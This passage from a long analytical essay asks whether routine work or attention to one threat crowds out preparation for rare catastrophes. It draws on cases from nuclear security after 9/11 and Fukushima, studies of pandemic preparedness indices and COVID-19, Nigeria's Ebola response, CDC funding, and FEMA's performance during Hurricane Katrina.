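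Companies resisted the order for years. *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11* (Lyman 2011) describes the dispute using the NRC's own chronology. The deadline was August 2002, but the NRC and the industry took nearly five years to agree on what the order required, and compliance and inspections took another two. The industry also avoided having to include the measures in plants' emergency plans. When the NRC inspected the measures after Fukushima, it found multiple gaps.

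Lyman is a longstanding critic of the industry, but his dates come from an NRC chronology, the *Mitigating Strategies History Document* (2011). It became public only in June 2011, more than a year after the NRC had finished it and three months after Fukushima. Lyman argues that secrecy allowed companies to fight the requirements in private while reassuring the public.

Japanese officials heard about B.5.b before the accident, when they visited the NRC for briefings in 2006 and 2008. The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012) quotes an official who said that the Americans gave them nothing in writing and barred them from taking notes or telling anyone else, including the companies that ran the plants. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) concluded that the accident "may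 have been preventable" if the regulator had passed the measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

Secrecy may not have been the main obstacle. The commission blamed Japanese regulators' negative attitude toward foreign ideas. *Japan to push antiterror measures at nuke plants*, another press report, says Tokyo dismissed suggestions that the Americans had passed on several times. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *State secrets law raises concern about safety of nuclear power plants*, TEPCO did not think the information was off limits to private companies. The company later said it would probably have noticed B.5.b if it had followed foreign safety work closely.

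The American equipment might also have failed at Fukushima. The NRC's *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, its July 2011 review of the accident's lessons, explains that plants had to store the equipment at least 300 feet from anything the same explosion might damage, but did not have to protect it from floods or earthquakes. Each plant needed only enough equipment for one reactor. At Fukushima three reactors lost cooling at once, and the tsunami could have washed the pumps away. The measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had gone beyond the American rules by buying more equipment and keeping it on high ground.

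The NRC corrected both faults. In March 2012 it ordered plants to prepare for an indefinite loss of installed alternating-current power at every reactor on a site at once. The industry's programme, FLEX, built on the equipment from 2002. By the time the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made the requirements permanent, plants had done most of the work, and the rule added only about $110,000 in costs per site.

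Some gaps remained. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) found that one plant's basic plan assumed its installed batteries would survive, even though Fukushima had lost most of its batteries.

Plants therefore had equipment that could help in a flood, but for ten years the NRC did not require them to protect it from floods. The NRC was responsible for both safety and security throughout, so this gap did not result from dividing them between separate regulators.

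### Y-12 and the Nuclear Security Summits

On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They reached the storage building, painted slogans on it and hit it with a hammer. The Department of Energy's inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude" at the site. A security camera that should have shown the activists had been broken for months. Guards were used to false alarms, and some who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

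Routine explains the security failure at Y-12. Guards had heard hundreds of harmless alarms and had come to assume that an alarm meant nothing, much as pilots became desensitised to false ground-proximity warnings. Officials also relied heavily on contractors' own assurances that security was good. Attention to nuclear safety hardly explains the failure, because Y-12 has no power reactors and its guards had one main job.

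By then, national leaders were paying unusual attention to nuclear security. President Obama invited 47 countries to a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010, and leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Countries made individual promises instead of waiting for everyone to agree on a treaty. Ukraine, for example, shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012.

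The leaders' summits ended in 2016, after Russia had refused to attend the last one. But uranium already removed from a country could no longer be stolen there, even if its leaders lost interest. The amendment to the physical protection convention came into force five weeks after the final summit, helped by countries that had promised to ratify it. A group of officials continued to meet. Many of the countries at the summits had also pledged to follow IAEA security guidance and accept visits from foreign reviewers, and they registered the pledge with the agency so that other countries could join. All of this was voluntary except the amendment, which binds only the countries that have joined it.

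### Zaporizhzhia

Neither treaty was designed for what happened at Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear power plant. Russian forces seized it on 4 March 2022 after fighting that set a training building on fire. Ukrainian staff had to run its six reactors under military occupation. They had shut down all six by September 2022, but the fuel still needed cooling, and the war repeatedly cut the plant's external power. In June 2023, the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water. In the autumn of 2025, the plant depended on diesel generators for about a month.

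The safety convention relies on the country where a plant stands to regulate it, but Ukraine's inspectors could not get in. The amended security convention excludes what armed forces do during an armed conflict and leaves that to the laws of war, which restrict attacks on nuclear power plants but allow exceptions. Planning for a design basis threat would not help either, because a company cannot be expected to hold off an army.

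The IAEA responded by treating safety and security together. In March 2022 its director general, Rafael Grossi, set out seven conditions for keeping any nuclear plant safe and secure during a war. They include intact buildings, working safety and security systems, reliable outside power and staff who can make decisions without undue pressure. IAEA experts have been stationed at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. They can report what they see but cannot make soldiers leave.

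The IAEA's help for Ukraine also depends on donors. Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises ‘serious’ safety concerns over sites in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the agency had delivered 31 shipments of equipment, worth more than €15.6 million, since November 2024. Grossi thanked 30 countries and the European Union for their voluntary contributions. In the same March 2025 statement, he said a February attack had badly damaged the structure over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor but had not released radiation.

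### Did safety crowd out security?

By 2010 the IAEA had a wide range of safety standards, while its guidance on security was "comparatively sparse". The four tests point mostly to causes other than safety crowding out security, though crowding out would be expected to produce the same gap.

The IAEA knew of the danger and had published recommendations on protecting nuclear material in 1972, but it lacked authority because governments had kept control of security. There is little evidence that safety work took the resources security needed. The amendment waited almost 11 years for governments to ratify it, and more security staff in Vienna could not have done that for them. Governments did find money for security after 2001, but they preferred to control how the agency spent it. A separate international agency working only on security would have faced the same governments and the same secrecy.

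Sovereignty and secrecy therefore did more than safety to hold security back. But governments have the authority within their own countries that the IAEA lacks, and can choose whether to give both subjects to one regulator.

The argument for combining safety and security is that someone has to settle conflicts between them and notice when equipment bought for one could serve the other. An accident can also create a security problem. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016) describes how the tsunami and the loss of power disabled lighting, barriers and intrusion detectors. Thousands of temporary workers then entered the site. *Potential Insider Threat Against Japanese Nuclear Facilities* (Ota, 2017) reports that at one point officials could not trace 198 of more than 13,000 workers, partly because some had given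 false names.

Japan's new regulator, which opened in 2012, covers both safety and security. It required portable equipment on the American model and a protected backup control centre at each plant, about 100 metres from the reactor, in case of an attack. The second requirement was enforced. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for building the centre. Background checks on workers have been weaker. Ota notes that companies had to carry them out without help from the police or intelligence agencies, using information the workers supplied about themselves.

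Some separation also has good reasons behind it. Guarding a plant requires skills that few reactor engineers have, and in a merged agency the larger safety staff might take most of the attention and money. Merging can also extend security's secrecy to safety information. The NRC treated much of the information about pumps and hoses, which are ordinary safety equipment, as sensitive because it had required them under a security order. A separate safety office might have published the same idea.

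The National Academies' committee recommended physically separating security systems from safety systems by giving security its own protected power supplies, so that it would keep working if an accident disabled the safety systems. But the committee also wanted the industry to add security equipment, such as portable lights and intrusion detectors, to the shared stocks it was building under FLEX, and to train guards for severe accidents.

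## Does routine public health prepare countries for pandemics?

Nuclear accidents and attacks are rare, but health departments deal with outbreaks every week. If routine work builds capacity for catastrophes in any field, it should do so in public health. Health workers vaccinate children, test for HIV, trace food poisoning to its source and discourage smoking, and the results show up in yearly statistics.

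Pandemic-specific work produces far fewer visible results until a pandemic arrives. It includes stockpiles of masks and drugs, plans for hospitals that run out of beds, legal powers to quarantine people or close borders, and vaccine platforms (designs that manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus).

Some work serves both routine public health and pandemic preparedness. The main federal grant for state preparedness has paid for laboratories, epidemiologists and emergency managers since 2002, and it now supports 62 American health departments. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (Trust for America's Health, 2026) describes how Washington state used the grant to build a system for moving medical supplies. During the 2023 wildfire season, the state used that system to deliver air cleaners within 24 hours of an order.

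### American preparedness money since 2002

Congress began the grant after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The grant provided about $940 million in 2002 and $735 million in 2026. Consumer prices rose by more than 80% in between, so it is now worth less than half as much. A separate grant for hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2003 to $307 million, and is worth about a third as much after inflation.

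Total spending on preparedness has held up better, because Congress later created new programmes to develop and buy vaccines and drugs. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that the 2026 budget gives those programmes almost $2 billion and the national stockpile another $1 billion. Together, these amounts are nearly three times the two grants for health departments and hospitals. Supplies are essential in a pandemic, but so are staff to distribute them and trace contacts.

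Routine funding did not grow much either. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, had a core budget of roughly $6.5 billion to $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Prices rose by about 20% over those ten years.

### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had many more COVID-19 deaths than most rich countries, and researchers began checking whether the scores were valid.

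Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between countries' preparedness scores and their COVID-19 death rates. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the better-prepared of the major European countries had more deaths per person early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

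Better-prepared countries looked worse partly because they recorded their COVID-19 cases and deaths more fully, as Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. Rich countries also have older populations, and the disease was far more dangerous to old people.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, allowed for both problems in a comparison of 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated how many people in each country would have caught the virus, and what share of them would have died, if all countries had shared the same income, age structure and other background conditions. Preparedness scores did not explain the remaining differences between countries, and neither did hospital beds, health spending or universal health coverage.

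Trust predicted infection rates better, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. But trust tends to be low where corruption and inequality are high, so something other than trust may be the cause. Trust also had no clear link with the chance that an infected person died.

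A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the scores. They calculated a ratio for each of 183 countries:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × number of people)

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times. A country's ratio is its excess deaths divided by the number it would have had at the American rate for each age group, so a country with 15,000 excess deaths instead of 10,000 has a ratio of 1.5. After adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that each additional 5 points on the 100-point index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

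Both studies adjusted for age and under-reporting, so those adjustments don't explain the difference between them. Both also took their death estimates from the same source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. Bollyky and colleagues used the 2019 edition of the index and Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition, but Ledesma and colleagues got almost the same result with the 2019 edition.

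The choice of outcome probably matters more. Deaths per person are infections per person multiplied by deaths per infection. If good preparation cuts each by 10%, deaths per person fall by 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), which is easier to detect than either 10% reduction. Bollyky and colleagues tested infections per person and deaths per infection separately, while Ledesma and colleagues tested deaths per person.

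The order of Bollyky and colleagues' calculations also led them to underestimate any effect of preparedness. They first removed the effects of income and other background conditions from the outcomes, then compared what was left with the preparedness scores. Because rich countries have higher scores, the first step removed some of the effect of preparedness along with the effect of income. If background conditions account for a share *R*² of the variation in scores, the estimate is only 1 − *R*² of the true effect, so an *R*² of one half would halve it. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this by putting income and preparedness into the same equation, though they adjusted for far fewer background conditions.

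Their favourable result is fragile, however. It disappeared when they used death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist. For countries scoring below 40, the Seattle institute's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the lower estimates rely too much on official counts, and cite a Zambian study that found ten times as many deaths as the government had reported. They may be right, but their result then depends on estimates of uncounted deaths. The income-adjusted result also has a p-value of 0.0015, above the cut-off of 0.0009 that they set because they ran 57 tests. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

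*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute over uncounted deaths by studying only countries with complete monthly death records, 59 in all. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within the group of rich countries and within the group of emerging economies. Most of the apparent benefit of preparedness was therefore a difference between richer and poorer countries. The sample leaves out most of the poorest countries, where preparedness might matter more.

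None of these studies isolates routine public health, but their findings about ordinary health care give little support to the idea that it prepares countries for pandemics. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between the strength of a country's health system and its death ratio after adjusting for income, although countries with better immunisation did have lower ratios. National scores also measure what a country has, which its government may fail to use. The United States had the 41st-lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries, which Ledesma and colleagues blame on conflicting state policies, mixed messages, and rules that delayed testing.

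### Nigeria's polio staff against Ebola

On 20 July 2014 a man ill with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million. Doctors at a private hospital treated him for malaria, and when that failed they suspected Ebola and isolated him. He may have exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital, and he died five days after he arrived. *Infectious disease outbreak preparedness and response in Nigeria* reports that some people feared a "potential apocalyptic urban outbreak".

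Nigeria opened an emergency operations centre for polio in October 2012. It brought government officials and foreign partners together under one manager, with clear tasks and deadlines. On 23 July the government sent key officers from that centre to Lagos to start a similar one for Ebola, led by the polio centre's deputy manager. According to Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, the government chose the manager for competence and experience with this kind of system rather than rank.

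The centre's main task was contact tracing. Epidemiologists listed everyone a patient might have infected, and tracers visited each contact daily for 21 days to take their temperature and look for symptoms. Anyone who fell ill went to an isolation ward for testing. If the test was positive, the epidemiologists listed that person's contacts too. The plan for Lagos called for more than 150 tracers, and by late September tracers there and elsewhere had made about 18,500 visits. Other teams went to some 26,000 households near the contacts' homes to explain the disease.

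Polio work had prepared staff for much of the Ebola response. They already searched communities for paralysed children, persuaded reluctant families to cooperate and used phones to track vaccination teams. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) reports that polio surveillance workers made up most of the technical staff who traced contacts. The WHO also moved 25 of its polio staff from unaffected states to the two with outbreaks.

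One contact secretly flew to the city of Port Harcourt while ill and started a second cluster. But the outbreak ended with 20 cases and eight deaths, and the WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October. Vaz and colleagues count 892 contacts, of whom the tracers lost only one. *Contact tracing following outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings* (Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues, 2017) gives the total as 899. In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the same epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000.

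Polio staff could not supply everything the Ebola response needed. Money reached the centre slowly, and the isolation ward opened late because few health workers were willing to treat Ebola patients without training. Treating these patients safely required separate preparation, and eleven of the patients were themselves health workers.

Most of these accounts come from officials who had reason to praise the response because their organisations ran it. Still, its speed and the transfer of named staff are good evidence of shared capacity. Using polio workers does not seem to have obviously harmed the polio programme. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* reports that wild polio cases fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015, though Nigeria confirmed in 2016 that it had missed some transmission.

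But the polio programme was not a typical broad health service. It had one disease to eradicate, foreign funding and its own emergency centre. Ebola was also well suited to contact tracing, because people with Ebola do not spread it before they have symptoms. Many people with COVID-19 spread the virus before they felt ill, so tracers often arrived too late.

Laboratories adapted more easily to COVID-19. In November 2021 scientists at an HIV research laboratory in Botswana were among the first to identify the Omicron variant. They had learned to read viral genes by studying HIV and could use the same skills on a new virus.

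### Warnings before 2020

Governments in some of the richest countries had warning that they were unprepared for a pandemic. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for one. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which an influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report on the exercise that October described inadequate funding, confusion about who was in charge, and shortages of protective equipment.

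The American exercise ended too late for officials to fix much before the real pandemic, but they had known about the shortage of masks for a decade. The national stockpile had released about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, or about 0.3% of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated a severe pandemic could require.

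This was neglect of a known danger, but it is not clear that routine work caused it. The stockpile's managers had limited money and spent much of it on defences against biological attack, such as anthrax vaccine. In 2018 the government moved the stockpile from the CDC to the office now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which deals only with emergencies. The move was too recent for the new managers to take most of the blame for the shortage of masks in 2020, but their narrower mandate did not prevent it.

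The evidence of crowding out is clearer in Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in 2024 that the government had paused or slowed much of its pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Officials had been moved to work on another emergency, not on routine health services. Some of the no-deal preparation later helped in the pandemic, because it had taught officials about the supply of medicines. The inquiry also found that Britain had planned mainly for influenza, so even a fully funded plan would have suited COVID-19 badly. Nuclear regulators made a similar mistake when they studied large pipe breaks and neglected small ones.

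### Had the CDC taken on too much?

The CDC began in 1946 as an office fighting malaria in the American South. It now also works on smoking, obesity, injuries, birth defects and much else. Critics say these duties distracted it from infectious disease, and point to its failure to provide a working coronavirus test in February 2020.

The testing failure is poor evidence for the claim, because staff working on smoking or obesity had no part in it. The CDC sent test kits to state laboratories, but many could not get valid results because of contamination and a design flaw. The mistakes happened in a laboratory that specialised in respiratory viruses. Federal rules then kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of February.

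Congress also assigns most of the CDC's money to particular programmes, so its director could not have moved the obesity budget to pandemic planning. If other programmes crowded out funding for pandemics, that would have happened mainly in Congress, as with offshore safety at the Minerals Management Service. Other duties could still have taken the director's attention away from pandemics. A record of how the agency's leaders spent their time before 2020, like the FSA's board minutes, would be better evidence on whether this happened than the agency's list of duties.

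Some of the supposed distractions, such as persuading people to eat better, may also reduce deaths in a respiratory pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that if no country's average body-mass index were above that of the slimmest quarter of countries, the share of infected people who died would fall by about 11%. This again assumes that the link is causal, and nobody knows how to lower a country's average weight that much.

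Defenders of the CDC reply that routine services were also underfunded. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (2025) estimates that the country was short about 80,000 state and local public health workers before COVID-19. The group's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports that government public health work received only about 3% of American health spending in 2024. The group campaigns for more public health funding, so it has an interest in finding shortages, but the flat CDC budget before 2021 supports its general point.

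Routine public health work and pandemic preparedness were both short of money. If routine work had been crowding out preparedness, routine work should have been well funded while preparedness shrank. Health departments received extra money in emergencies, but they could not build a permanent workforce with grants that were about to expire.

### Universal coverage and health security

The same division exists internationally between universal health coverage, which means that everyone can get health care without financial hardship, and health security, which means preventing and controlling outbreaks that threaten large numbers of people. Lal and colleagues argued in *Fragmented health systems in COVID-19* (2021) that governments and donors had pursued the two separately, and that countries needed to invest in both together.

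Routine public health and pandemic preparedness should help each other. A feverish patient who cannot afford a clinic may infect many people before anyone notices an outbreak, and a country that controls an outbreak early can keep its clinics open. *Interventions for Maintenance of Essential Health Service Delivery during the COVID-19 Response* reports that refills of HIV medicine in Uganda fell by 30% between the first and second quarters of 2020, when health services were disrupted.

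*The synergistic impact of Universal Health Coverage and Global Health Security* attributes the gap to scarce resources and to domestic and international political pressure. Donors can widen it. In Ethiopia, the government, UN agencies and communities prioritized universal coverage and health promotion, while the American CDC and the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had more influence over health security. *Analyzing efforts to synergize the global health agenda of universal health coverage* found that disease surveillance there was poorly integrated with ordinary care. Even a good donor-funded outbreak laboratory will receive few samples if the nearest clinic has no nurse to collect them.

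This argument is hard to reconcile with Bollyky and colleagues' finding that universal health coverage did not predict how countries fared in COVID-19. Perhaps coverage helps only when a government acts early. It may also matter more for diseases that clinics can recognise and treat than for a new virus that spreads before symptoms appear.

### The Pandemic Agreement and American cuts

On 20 May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. It commits countries to strengthen their ordinary health systems as well as their defences against pandemics. It does not allow the WHO to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

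The WHO pandemic agreement is still not in force, because governments left its hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for a separate annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that share. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 must then ratify it.

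Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported in October that they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to supervise it. They now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States will probably not join. Its withdrawal from the WHO, which President Trump announced on his first day back in office, took effect in January 2026.

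At home, his administration has tried to shrink both routine and pandemic-specific work. It proposed halving the CDC's budget for 2026. The plan would have cut the main state preparedness grant by 52%, according to the *Friday Letter* of ASPPH, an association of public health schools. Congress rejected most of this, but by May 2026 the CDC had lost about 3,600 workers, or 28% of its staff, since the autumn of 2024. In August 2025 the administration also cancelled 22 vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

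Grants already promised also became less dependable, which makes it hard for health departments to hire staff such as epidemiologists. In March 2025 the administration tried to take back about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, most of it for disease surveillance and laboratories, according to McKillop and colleagues. Courts blocked this for the states that sued. In February 2026 the administration moved to suspend another $600 million in grants to four states before a court intervened, according to Crowley's *Public health needs steady budgets*.

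Routine protection has also weakened. The country had 2,285 confirmed measles cases in 2025, the most since 1991, and in November 2026 it lost the measles elimination status it had held for 26 years. *Statement on the United States Losing Its Measles Elimination Status* (Trust for America's Health, 2026) attributes the loss to falling vaccination rates. Those rates were already falling before 2025, so the cuts cannot be the whole explanation. But vaccinating people against a new virus would require many of the same clinics and records, and the same public confidence.

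The 2027 budget request comes close to the experiment that critics of a broad CDC would want. It would narrow the agency and move or close many of its programmes on chronic disease and injury, while maintaining or increasing some funding for infectious disease surveillance. But it would also substantially cut state and local preparedness, so the money saved on routine duties would not go to the departments that respond first. Trust for America's Health calculates that the work would lose 31% of its funding, even after allowing for programmes that would move elsewhere. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to reject the reorganisation, as it did the year before.

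## Did counterterrorism weaken preparation for hurricanes?

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and more than 1,500 people died. Critics complained that American emergency management had neglected hurricanes to prepare for terrorism, which had become the government's focus in the reorganisation prompted by the September 11 attacks four years earlier. Large terrorist attacks and great hurricanes are both tail risks, so if the critics were right, preparing for one rare catastrophe, rather than routine work, drew attention away from another. Something similar happened when nuclear regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks and overlooked small ones.

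### One system for every disaster

All-hazards planning is based on the fact that different disasters create many of the same needs. Officials may have to evacuate a city, shelter the people who leave and restore power whether the cause is a storm or a bomb, so they can build those capabilities once and use them for either.

Integrated emergency management is the separate idea that one organisation should handle all four phases of a disaster: mitigation (such as stricter building codes), preparedness, response and recovery. An agency could plan for every hazard and still break this principle by leaving the response to another organisation.

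President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979, partly to bring the phases of emergency management together. The agency spent much of the rest of the Cold War preparing for nuclear attack, and it responded badly when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Outside reviewers called it "a patient in triage". President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run Arkansas's emergency office, to lead FEMA, and later studies credited him with turning it around. FEMA's mandate was broad throughout its failure and recovery.

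### FEMA joins Homeland Security

In March 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies. The law that created the department made it responsible for natural disasters as well as terrorism. But in January 2004 its first secretary, Tom Ridge, moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to a former Justice Department office that specialised in terrorism and law enforcement. His aides argued that preparing for terrorism required the police. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had warned Ridge that separating preparedness from response would make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated".

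The grants had given FEMA a reason to work with the states between disasters. Alabama's emergency director said that the states now saw FEMA's staff only when there was a disaster, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's Katrina report. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced in July 2005 that FEMA would lose its remaining preparedness work too, but that change took effect only after Katrina.

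FEMA was also losing people. When Katrina struck, FEMA had about 500 vacancies in an agency of 2,500, and eight of its ten regional directors were serving temporarily.

FEMA's national response teams at first benefited from the new interest in terrorism. Before September 2001 they met for training at least once a year, and afterwards they held three or four major exercises. Then the money stopped, and by 2005 teams that had once had 125 to 175 members each had about 25. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field coordinators warned Michael Brown, the agency's director, in a memo that the teams were unprepared and had no money for training or equipment. He did not reply, and later said he had been unable to get the funds.

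Brown blamed the department for taking $80 million from FEMA's operating budget in 2003 and $90 million in 2004. Department officials denied that these were cuts. The breakdown they gave House investigators, printed in *A Failure of Initiative*, suggests that less of the money went to counterterrorism than to reorganising the government. About $44 million, or a quarter of the total, went to offices concerned mainly with terrorism or transport security, and most of that was for work that FEMA no longer did. Nearly all the rest paid for setting up and running the new department and for its auditors.

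### What the grants bought

Most of the new federal money for police, fire and other emergency services was for terrorism. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by congressional auditors that came out weeks before Katrina, gives the amounts for that fiscal year:

| Grant programme | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Grants | about $1.1 billion | Terrorism |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | $885 million | Terrorism |
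| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | $400 million | Terrorism |
| Assistance to Firefighters | $715 million | All hazards |
| Emergency Management Performance Grants | $180 million | All hazards |
| Other programmes | $65 million | All hazards |

The three terrorism programmes received 71% of the money. The two largest had received only $130 million between them in 2001. Grants for all hazards also grew over those years, though more slowly, so most of the counterterrorism money was new rather than taken from hurricane preparation. However, the firefighters' grants had fallen from $750 million in 2004, and the White House proposed $500 million for 2006.

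The auditors also interviewed an unrepresentative sample of 69 emergency departments. Of the 39 that answered a question about the federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and its officials said federal funding rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism.

The department's defenders replied that equipment bought to respond to terrorism also works in a storm. GAO gave them some support, reporting that of the 36 capabilities the department had listed as necessary for emergency services, 30 applied to all kinds of disaster, even though 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the list were terrorist attacks. A former official said that fiscal 2004 grants had paid for $925 million of radios and other equipment to help different services communicate, and $140 million of chemical protection suits.

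These government spending figures don't measure whether the equipment helped. Much of it could not have helped during Katrina because the storm destroyed the towers and power supplies that the radios depended on, so storm-proof networks would have been more useful than compatible radios.

The department had also introduced a common command system so that responders from different places could work under one structure. But a national terrorism exercise in April 2005 showed that officials at every level did not understand it. Louisiana officials were still receiving basic training in the system two days after the storm, too late for this disaster, though the training might have helped in a later one.

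Letting cities use counterterrorism equipment in other disasters is also different from planning for all hazards. Suppose a city expects a serious flood once in 50 years and a chemical attack once in 2,000. It can afford either boats that would save 200 people in the flood or protective suits that would save 1,000 in the attack. The boats would save an average of four lives a year (200 ÷ 50) and the suits half a life (1,000 ÷ 2,000). But if every purchase has to be useful against terrorism, the city will still buy the suits.

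New Orleans's homeland security director, Terry Ebbert, asked to spend grant money on cheap aluminium boats for rescuing people from floods, and federal officials refused. But the city itself had turned down its fire department's request for six boats in 2004. When Katrina arrived, the fire department had no boats and the police had five.

### Hurricane Pam

Officials had known for decades that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, much of which lies below sea level. In 1998, after Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city, Louisiana asked FEMA to help it plan for a direct hit. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) found that the federal government took nearly five years to approve funding for the planning. The delay began before September 2001, so counterterrorism cannot explain all of it.

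In July 2004 federal, state and local officials finally met to work through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. They concluded that the flood could threaten 60,000 lives and trap hundreds of thousands of people. The exercise left out one of the hardest problems, how to evacuate about 100,000 residents who had no transport of their own. Organisers then delayed follow-up workshops because they lacked money, in one case just $15,000 for travel. FEMA had asked for $100 million for catastrophe planning in fiscal 2004, but the Department of Homeland Security refused.

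The plans were still unfinished when Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. Rescuers used one idea from the exercise, taking people to high ground where food, water and transport were supposed to be waiting, but often these had not arrived. On the day of landfall, Brown promised Louisiana 500 buses, but FEMA did not ask the Department of Transportation for them until early Wednesday, two days later. They began to arrive in large numbers only on Thursday. More than 20,000 people spent most of a week in the Superdome, a sports stadium without working plumbing, and about 19,000 gathered at a convention centre that the mayor had opened without supplying food or water.

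The Coast Guard was also part of Homeland Security and had taken on more counterterrorism work after 2001. Its mandate is very broad, from fisheries to drug smuggling. Yet it rescued more than 33,000 people. *Federal Preparations*, another chapter of the Senate report, attributes this to well-practised hurricane plans and a willingness to act without waiting for a request. Joining Homeland Security therefore did not necessarily ruin an agency's response to a storm. But the Coast Guard had kept its own crews, aircraft and training, while FEMA had few responders of its own and depended on relationships with the states that the reorganisation had weakened.

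### How three inquiries divided the blame

The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* blamed local, state and federal government. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, and the mayor of New Orleans, Ray Nagin, delayed a mandatory evacuation until 19 hours before landfall, although they had adequate warning 56 hours before. The committee thought Chertoff should have invoked the plan for catastrophes, under which federal agencies prepare and move supplies without waiting for the states to ask. It also concluded that FEMA had lost staff, had not trained its teams and had been separated from preparedness work, and that these problems had made its poor performance "all but inevitable" in a disaster of that size.

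The Senate committee agreed that Homeland Security had weakened FEMA, but it blamed the department's leaders and found no evidence that the merger itself was the problem. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the merger allowed those leaders to move FEMA's grants and refuse its requests for money. The committee also had some reason to defend the merger, because it had helped create the department. Its better argument was that a separate FEMA would leave states dealing with one federal system for storms and another for attacks.

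The White House said it was not trying to assign blame, but its review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*, acknowledged that the department had scattered FEMA's planning work among other offices and had not maintained its regional staff. This is some of the better evidence that the reorganisation did harm, because the administration was criticising its own reorganisation.

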